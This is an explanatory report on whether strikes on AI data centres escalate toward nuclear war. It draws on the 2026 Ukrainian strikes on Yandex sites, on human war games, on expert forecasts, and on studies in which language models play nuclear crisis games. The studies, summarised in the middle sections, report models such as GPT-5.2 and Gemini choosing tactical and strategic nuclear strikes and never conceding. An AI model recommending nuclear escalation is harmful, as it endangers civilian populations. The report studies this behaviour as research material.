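Russia began its campaign against Ukrainian data centres in September. On 25 September it damaged Datagroup's data centre in a Kyiv office building, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day it hit Cosmonova's data centre, which had to shut down, taking several television channels off the air. Russia's Defence Ministry said the centres processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army, as Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports. By 8 October Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026).

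Ukraine then hit five Russian sites in 11 days, going by the dates in an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

| Date | Place and owner | What the site held | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Yandex | Two of Yandex's three supercomputers | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Kaluga, Yandex | The company's largest data centre, at 63 megawatts | Several modules knocked out |
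| 11 October | Vladimir, Yandex | The third supercomputer | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Sberbank | An AI hub, still under construction | The bank disclosed little |
| 18 October | St Petersburg, VKontakte | Servers for a social network | The company disclosed little |

*Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt at Sasovo and that Yandex said no employees were injured at Kaluga. But the outages affected millions of people. Yandex runs much of Russia's email, mapping, payments and taxi booking, and some users couldn't access their money. Arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings.

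What happened to the AI hardware is less clear. On 12 October the fate of the three supercomputers was still uncertain, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that a month later Yandex said it had restored about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest. The permanent loss suggests the strikes destroyed some storage equipment. They probably destroyed some AI chips too, since both buildings that housed the supercomputers shut down completely.

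In October most experts predicted that repairs would take months or years. The sites hit that month made up about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, yet most services were running again by 11 November, although full repairs could take up to six months. An attacker who wanted to hold back an AI project for years would therefore probably have to strike repeatedly, and might also have to strike the project abroad. Russian companies began looking for foreign capacity after the strikes, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026), and a developer whose training site had burned down could do the same.

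### Moscow's response

Vladimir Putin did not comment publicly on the data centre strikes for a week. On 15 October he told a business congress, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it." The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) treated this as confirmation that Russia was retaliating for the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank. Meduza's *'They started it. We're responding.' Putin warns Ukraine* (2026) presented that reading as less certain, because Putin could have been talking about Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres. He was replying to the founder of Wildberries, an online retailer whose warehouses Ukraine had hit.

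Kyiv called its strikes a response to the Russian attacks of September, so each government said the other had started it. They disagreed partly because the exchange already included power stations, oil refineries and warehouses. This is a problem for an agreed escalation ladder, which depends on both sides recognising which rung they are on.

Russia's military response is also hard to isolate. On 10 October it struck a data centre in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a Russian state media report, counted five such attacks in October from the Defence Ministry's announcements. But Russia had already hit the data centres of eight companies in about two weeks before the first Yandex strike. The two counts use different methods and can only be compared roughly, but they don't suggest that Russia attacked data centres more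 often after losing its own. It may have retaliated against other targets. Russian forces had been bombing Kyiv almost around the clock since September, so an extra raid would be hard to spot.

The exchange continued into December. On 5–6 December Ukrainian missiles and drones reportedly attacked a plant in the Tver region that makes cruise missile fuel (Ivanyshyn, *Ukrainian missiles, drones reportedly target Russian chemical plant in Tver Oblast*, 2026). Ukraine had last attacked the plant on 9 October, the day it hit the Kaluga data centre. On 7 December Russia's Defence Ministry said its forces had struck a data centre in Kharkiv belonging to the telecoms company Ukrtelecom (Sputnik, *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces*, 2026).

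Russian officials have also talked about nuclear weapons. On 23 November Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, published an article in a law journal. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as writing that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. Medvedev has made similar threats several times since 2022 and holds little direct power. A week earlier, Putin had joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one.

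Medvedev added that Russia had so far seen no "direct necessity" to use nuclear weapons, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The institute thinks the Kremlin makes such threats to get Western governments to restrain Ukraine. It also points to Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024, which allows a nuclear response to a mass launch of drones and missiles across the border. Some Ukrainian raids might well qualify under that wording. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in reply, so the doctrine is better read as a list of cases in which Russia reserves the right to use them than as a prediction that it will.

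Бурдейная (2026) reports in *Не совпадает по времени* that in early December some Russian pro-war bloggers threatened Ukraine with a nuclear strike over an incident at the Sarov nuclear research centre. The bloggers have no say over Russia's arsenal, and their complaint was not about data centres. None of these nuclear statements singled out the strikes on Yandex, which suggests that Moscow did not treat the loss of AI hardware as a special provocation.

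### The bomber attack of June 2025

Ukraine had already hit targets more closely tied to Russia's nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 its security service launched drones from trucks it had smuggled into Russia and parked near several air bases, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those. Many were long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons and that Russia had used to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine. A few days later Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Kyiv and other cities and called it a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts".

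| | Bombers, June 2025 | Yandex sites, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part in Russia's nuclear deterrent | Direct, though Russia relies more on its land and submarine missiles | None known |
| Part in the war | Fired missiles at Ukraine | Mostly civilian services |
| Replacement | Russia no longer builds these models | Sanctions make the chips hard to buy |
| Effect on daily life | Slight | Widespread outages |
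| Russian reply | Conventional attacks on cities | More conventional attacks, some on data centres |

The bomber attack was the harder test of Russian restraint. Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use in response to an attack that would weaken its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and an attack on strategic bombers comes close to that description. After Moscow responded to the bomber attack with conventional weapons, few people would have expected a nuclear response to the loss of Yandex's servers. The October strikes therefore added less information than they would have if they had come first.

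Still, the attack on the bombers is an incomplete guide to how a government would respond to a strike on an AI project. Russia could lose 10 or 20 aircraft and still destroy any attacker with its remaining missiles. A government that expected AI to decide the future balance of power might think it had no such reserve if it lost its leading project. Both cases also come from one war and one group of leaders in Moscow, so they are no more independent of each other than the repeated clashes between India and Pakistan.

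### How far the Yandex strikes carry

The strikes rule out the extreme view that a nuclear-armed state would automatically treat the destruction of major AI facilities on its territory as a reason for nuclear war. They also support two practical claims in the case for MAIM, that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data centre and that an attack on a data centre can cause few or no deaths.

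Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and it isn't obvious whether that makes Russia's restraint stronger or weaker evidence that China would hold back after an American strike. Russia did not have to fear a Ukrainian nuclear reply, so something else held it back. Beijing, facing thousands of American warheads, might have an even stronger reason for restraint. But Moscow knew that the drones over Sasovo could not be the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. Chinese commanders could not be so sure about incoming American missiles, especially if the attack also hit radars and communications on the way to its target. State Department planners worried about this kind of misreading in 1964, and Ukraine's strikes did not test that risk.

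The war between Russia and Ukraine was also in its fifth year, and a strike in the middle of a full-scale war can't show whether such a strike would start one. Russia could respond to the loss of a data centre by continuing to fight as before, and its leaders did not have to decide overnight what the attack meant. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre in peacetime, any response by China would be a new decision, probably made under great public pressure.

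No one thought Yandex was about to build superintelligence, either. One Russian university puts the country's AI three to five years behind that of the United States and China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020. Its most powerful supercomputer ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since fallen out of the top 100. The Kaluga site was designed for 63 megawatts, while the largest AI campuses in the United States are designed for more than 1,000. Putin has made AI central to his economic plans, but Russia was already behind, so losing those machines meant falling further behind rather than losing a lead.

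Ukraine also chose these targets from many possible ones. It had attacked refineries and then retailers' warehouses before it turned to data centres, so it had seen how Russia reacted to each, and it attacked Russian data centres only after Russia had attacked its own. A reply in kind is probably one of the safer moves, because the other side has already treated that sort of target as acceptable. If Kyiv considered more dangerous strikes and rejected them, they do not appear in this record. Kyiv was still willing to take risks, though. On the day it announced the Kaluga strike, it also said it had hit a research institute for launch complexes and a centre for eliminating intercontinental missiles, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

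The data centre at Sasovo occupies part of the former premises of a machine-tool plant that supplies defence companies, and at first it was unclear which of the two Ukraine had meant to hit. President Volodymyr Zelensky then described the strike as an answer to Russia's attacks on data centres, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'* (2026). Kyiv had enough reason to hit Yandex without considering AI, because shutting Yandex down disrupted the Russian economy and made ordinary Russians feel the effects of the war. In an attack under MAIM, by contrast, the attacker's purpose would be to stop the AI project, and the victim would know that.

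Only two months have passed since the first Yandex strike, so the outcome is censored in the same way as those of past clashes. Some consequences take much longer to appear. For example, Russia widened its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, more than two and a half years after its full-scale invasion began. Russia, or another government whose data centres have been hit, could still declare that it will treat a future attack on its main AI sites as an attack on the state. That would make the next strike more dangerous than the last, even though the strikes so far have not led to escalation.

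### Carrying a rate from one kind of target to another

A rate of escalation to nuclear use is an average over past cases, so it applies to a new class of target only if the mix of cases is similar or we can adjust for the difference. Suppose that 90% of past strikes hit things the victim could do without, with a 1% risk of nuclear use, and 10% hit things it considered vital, with a 20% risk. The overall rate is 2.9%. If 90% of the targets in the new class are vital, the rate there is 18.1%, even though the risk for each type of target is the same. We can adjust for this if the past cases include enough strikes on vital targets to measure their risk, and if vital targets of the old and new kinds carry the same risk. For AI facilities the first condition fails, because nobody has struck a project that a nuclear-armed state regarded as vital. Evidence for the second could come from records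 of how leaders ranked different losses, or from a pair of rivals that had responded in the same way to attacks on both kinds of target. For a strike on a Chinese data centre, the most useful evidence would be Chinese documents or private statements that compared its loss with that of something an enemy had already attacked.

Without such evidence, the October strikes should change our estimates only slightly. If we treat the five strikes as independent, the formula for a record without nuclear use gives an upper limit of 45%, at 95% confidence, on the risk that each would lead to nuclear use. But the strikes were one campaign, and Moscow responded to them with one set of decisions. If we count them as a single case, the upper limit rises to 95%.

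The strikes are even weaker evidence if the risk in Ukraine's case may have little to do with the risk between the United States and China. An analyst might think a strike on a rival's AI project is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 50% risk of nuclear use. If the same risk applied to Ukraine's campaign, the absence of nuclear use there would raise the analyst's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 66%. If the analyst sees only a one-in-five chance that the two cases share the same risk, and otherwise thinks they are unrelated, confidence rises to just 53%. Historians can argue for a higher chance because fear of nuclear war restrains leaders everywhere, but even at four in five, confidence would rise only to 63%.

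## Simulated crises, war games and expert forecasts

Researchers can simulate a strike on a rival state's AI project to study how the rival might respond, an experiment no government will run in reality. They can also run the same crisis many times and change one detail, such as the target.

The main advantage of simulated crises and war games is that researchers decide who faces which situation. If leaders strike mostly when it looks safe, the historical record understates the average danger of a strike. A researcher who picked occasions at random and ordered a strike on each would measure that average, because the sample would include the dangerous occasions that leaders usually avoid. Random assignment also allows fair comparisons. If a coin toss decides whether a team of players loses an air base or a data centre, any difference in how hard the teams hit back must come from the target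 or from chance.

War games work only if the players respond as a real government would. They also cover only the situations their designers thought of, and nobody has a complete list of possible crises to sample from. A designer who picks the most dramatic crises can distort the results as much as cautious leaders distort the historical record.

### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, across seven scenarios such as a test of an alliance or a race for minerals.

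In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Both actions took effect at the same time. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Any move at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of escalating further by accident.

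Payne reports tactical nuclear strikes, which use smaller weapons against military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack, which would destroy cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2. When one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

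The 95% figure is less striking than it sounds, because two players who picked at random would reach tactical use or higher in nearly every game. Six of the 30 options are at that level, and an average game has about 31 choices. The count may also include a game or two in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, because the two gravest threats rank above tactical use on Payne's scale. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which is more surprising because random players would have done so about a quarter of the time.

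The rules and scenarios also pushed the models towards escalation. Aggression won territory, and one scenario included the warning, "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Still, a government would also face a deadline if it expected a rival's AI project to leave it permanently behind within months.

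Payne always made State A the aggressor, though each model played both states. The games therefore show how the models handled a crisis that one side had already decided to press, but provide little evidence about which crises a leader would start.

Payne offers two explanations for why the models used nuclear weapons in the games when no government has used them in war since 1945. Models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Or survivorship bias may make the taboo against nuclear use look stronger than it is, since "we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use". Taken literally, the quoted claim is too strong, because historians would have survived a nuclear attack to record it. But Payne is right that the taboo may never have faced enough pressure to break it. The games can't settle which explanation is correct, because models without fear would escalate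 however strong the human taboo is.

### The same kind of choice, asked once

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions instead of whole games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country made the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

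In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. In one example, China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes during a war. Gemini recommended that the United States threaten to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued, and rejected both a nuclear strike and doing nothing.

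Nuclear use made up at most 2% of any model's escalation answers, while nuclear threats made up 8–22%, depending on the model. The models recommended one or the other 31% of the time for North Korea, 12% for China and 10% for the United States. When Jensen and colleagues added two sentences, one saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and one raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose by four to eight percentage points for three of the eight models.

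That last result is relevant because a victim might see the loss of its leading AI project as a threat to its survival. It suggests that describing an attack this way makes some models slightly more likely to recommend nuclear threats. However, Jensen and colleagues never tested the sentence about survival without the one about a nuclear strike, so the effect of the survival sentence alone is unknown.

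The answers were also unstable. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A single run of a simulated crisis is therefore weak evidence even about the model used.

### Why the two results look so different

A game gives the players many chances to use a nuclear weapon, so nuclear use in 95% of games does not necessarily contradict nuclear use in under 2% of answers. If each choice has the same independent chance of a nuclear move, the risk of at least one such move grows over a game of 31 choices, as it does over repeated strikes.

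| Type of move | Chance per choice | Chance of at least one in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, average model in the benchmark | 0.7% | 20% |
| Nuclear use, highest model in the benchmark | 2% | 47% |
| Nuclear threat or use, lowest model in the benchmark | 8% | 92% |
| Tactical use or higher, random choice in Payne's game | 20% | 99.9% |

The two studies agree well on nuclear threats. Even the least threatening model in the benchmark would make a nuclear threat or use a nuclear weapon in most games of this length, and all of Payne's games included nuclear signalling. The number of choices explains only part of the gap between them in nuclear use. Nuclear use in 95% of games would require a chance of about 9% per choice, which is several times the highest rate in the benchmark.

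The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from the studies' set-up. GPT-5.2 was tested in both. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions, but reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games. If the set-up can change one model's behaviour this much, neither figure is a fixed property of the model or a usable estimate of how often a real crisis would go nuclear.

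### What model games can say about people

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who would run a war. They also find the models' aggression unsurprising, because the classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. This selection effect in the training text could make models more aggressive than the officials who wrote it.

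The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the models in the benchmark learned from much the same literature and hardly ever recommended nuclear use. Training text may make models prone to threats, while the rules of a particular game determine whether they go further.

Leo Keay, who uses language models to study American nuclear strategy, defends the method in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Keay ran hundreds of simulations, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The first use of nuclear weapons tended to come when a state was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was in danger, and the escalation often stayed limited. Keay gives no rates and says the aim is to explore the paths a war could take, not to predict which one it will take.

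That is a reasonable use for a simulation. A planner who had assumed that only a threat to national survival could lead to nuclear use would learn to look for danger earlier. Keay adds that exercises with human players led to the same conclusion, but the models' instructions included insights from war games, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

Payne's answer to the critics is to calibrate the models against people. A few projects have run crisis games with both. Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, gave the same imaginary Taiwan Strait crisis to a committee of people and to OpenAI's GPT-4. With only one committee of each kind, any difference might come from chance or from who took part. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI opponent in an Arctic crisis, to test whether the AI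 could behave credibly as a state. Players may find an opponent convincing even if a real government would have acted differently.

In the best comparison so far, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same simulated crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the models exaggerate the risk of nuclear use.

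### Games and surveys with people

Experiments with people bear more directly on how a government would respond to an attack. In 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published one of the largest, a war game with 580 players. Teams led a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with another. Some learned that they could disable the rival's nuclear command systems with a cyberattack, and some learned that their own systems were vulnerable to one.

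Fear of being vulnerable did not push teams to use nuclear weapons early, which is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that the victim of a strike would launch its weapons for fear of losing them. But vulnerable teams were more inclined to let lower commanders or machines launch weapons, which makes an accident more likely. Teams that could disable the rival's systems became overconfident and more aggressive in attacking its nuclear forces. An attacker who felt sure that a strike on an AI facility could be contained might make the same mistake.

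In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Schneider described attacks on the United States to members of the American public and varied only the means of attack. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when they judged the damage to be similar. This supports the order of MAIM's ladder, which puts covert sabotage and cyberattacks before missiles. It also suggests that a government can't assume a missile strike will get the same response as a cyberattack that destroys the same chips.

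A 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino varied the death toll instead. Americans read about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city could force a surrender and spare 20,000 American soldiers. Almost 60% approved of the strike, and approval was about the same whether the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians or two million. Public opinion may therefore do little to restrain a government in a war that is going badly. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and respondents did not have to order the strike themselves.

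Players in a war game know that nobody will die, which probably makes them bolder than real leaders. Panda and Reddie reply that a war game is more realistic than a survey, because experienced players bring their professional habits and have to live with their decisions for the rest of the game. The discussion afterwards can also reveal why players acted as they did. An article in War on the Rocks recommends running a game several times with different players, so that one unusual team does not determine the result.

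Random assignment also helps when teams face no real danger. If that makes every team equally bold, the overall rate of retaliation will be too high, but the difference between two targets could still be about right. Comparisons between targets are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves, but they would still be misleading if real fear mattered much more for one target than for another.

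No public exercise appears to have tested how a nuclear-armed government would respond if a rival bombed its main AI project. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players advised the American president during an AI crisis, but the crisis was a cyberattack by AI agents. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that used a war game to discuss which American choices would discourage a nuclear-armed enemy from escalating. The exercise CNAS proposed would cover when and how Washington should act, and would be more useful if it also had a team playing Beijing after the strike.

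A good test would give teams the role of the attacked government and vary only the target. Suppose that 10% of teams would strike the attacker's home territory after losing an air base, and 30% after losing the country's leading AI project. Researchers would need about 62 teams for each target to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With five players per team, that is 620 people, only slightly more than Schneider and her colleagues recruited. The experiment could show whether players regard an AI project as a special kind of loss, but it could not measure the chance of nuclear war, which might be too small to appear in 124 games.

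### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask well-informed people for a probability. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

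| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

The experts' answers vary widely around the median, and even the middle half of them span a factor of more than 18. These forecasts date from spring 2024, before the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan and before the attacks on data centres. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which announces a talk on a later article about the survey, also gives these medians for experts and superforecasters.

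Williams and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030, including a conflict between the United States and China with more than 500 deaths in a year. After such a conflict, the median expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be 1.8 times as high, and the median superforecaster's would double. Applied to the group medians, these multipliers would raise the forecast from 5% to about 9% for experts and from 1% to about 2% for superforecasters.

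These are among the few published estimates that come close to measuring the risk of a clash between the two leading AI powers, but they come from only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters. They also concern a different event. A limited strike on a data centre might kill far fewer than 500 people, and a nuclear reply that killed a million would not count as a catastrophe in these forecasts. The increase also reflects more than the effects of the conflict itself, because forecasters who learned of such a conflict would conclude that relations had become worse than they thought.

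The answers also differ between rivalries. The median superforecaster would not change the forecast after a similar conflict between India and Pakistan. Forecasters evidently do not treat all nuclear-armed pairs as one reference class, although the smaller Indian and Pakistani arsenals may explain part of the difference. The fighting between the two countries in May 2025, which killed around 70 people, would have been too small to count as such a conflict.

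If someone deliberately detonated a nuclear weapon outside a test, the median expert's forecast of the risk of catastrophe would rise fourfold and the median superforecaster's 6.7 times, which implies risks of about 20% and 7%. Both groups therefore seem to expect that most nuclear use would stop well short of 10 million deaths, though there has been no case since 1945 to learn from. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study with separate questions about nuclear use and the escalation that might follow. Separate questions are more useful to a planner, who needs to know the risk of any nuclear reply to a strike.

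### New information or the same short record

Forecasters do more than extrapolate from the record. By 2024 the world had gone 79 years without a nuclear attack. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to those years, would give a 21% chance of at least one more attack by 2045. Both groups gave much lower figures, partly because a catastrophe as large as the one in the question is less likely than a single attack. Many forecasters also argued that leaders are mostly rational and that mutual assured destruction deters them even in wartime.

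But much of the evidence for that argument comes from the same quiet decades, and people who gave low forecasts often cited the absence of nuclear use since 1945. Anyone who combines a forecast with the historical record therefore risks counting the record twice. For example, an analyst might start out thinking that a 1% and a 10% risk of nuclear use per clash are equally likely. The six undisputed clashes raise the analyst's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 64%. If a forecaster favours the lower figure because of those same six clashes, and the analyst treats that forecast as new evidence of equal strength, confidence rises to 76% even though the forecast adds no new information.

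It is also hard to tell which forecasters are right. Most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within about six months. If there is no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, that will be only weak evidence for a 1% forecast over a 5% one, because the first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 95%. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median forecast was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but there was an 80% chance of that even if the forecast was right.

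Williams and colleagues tried to address this by including questions that resolve in 2026 and 2030, and by rewarding people for predicting what the median expert would say. They cite evidence that the second method can produce forecasts as accurate as those from people rewarded for being right. This method may work well when the typical expert has good information, but it can't correct an error that the experts share. Experts forecasting the effects of a strike on an AI project would all be reasoning from the same few clashes and the same untested ideas about how the victim would respond.
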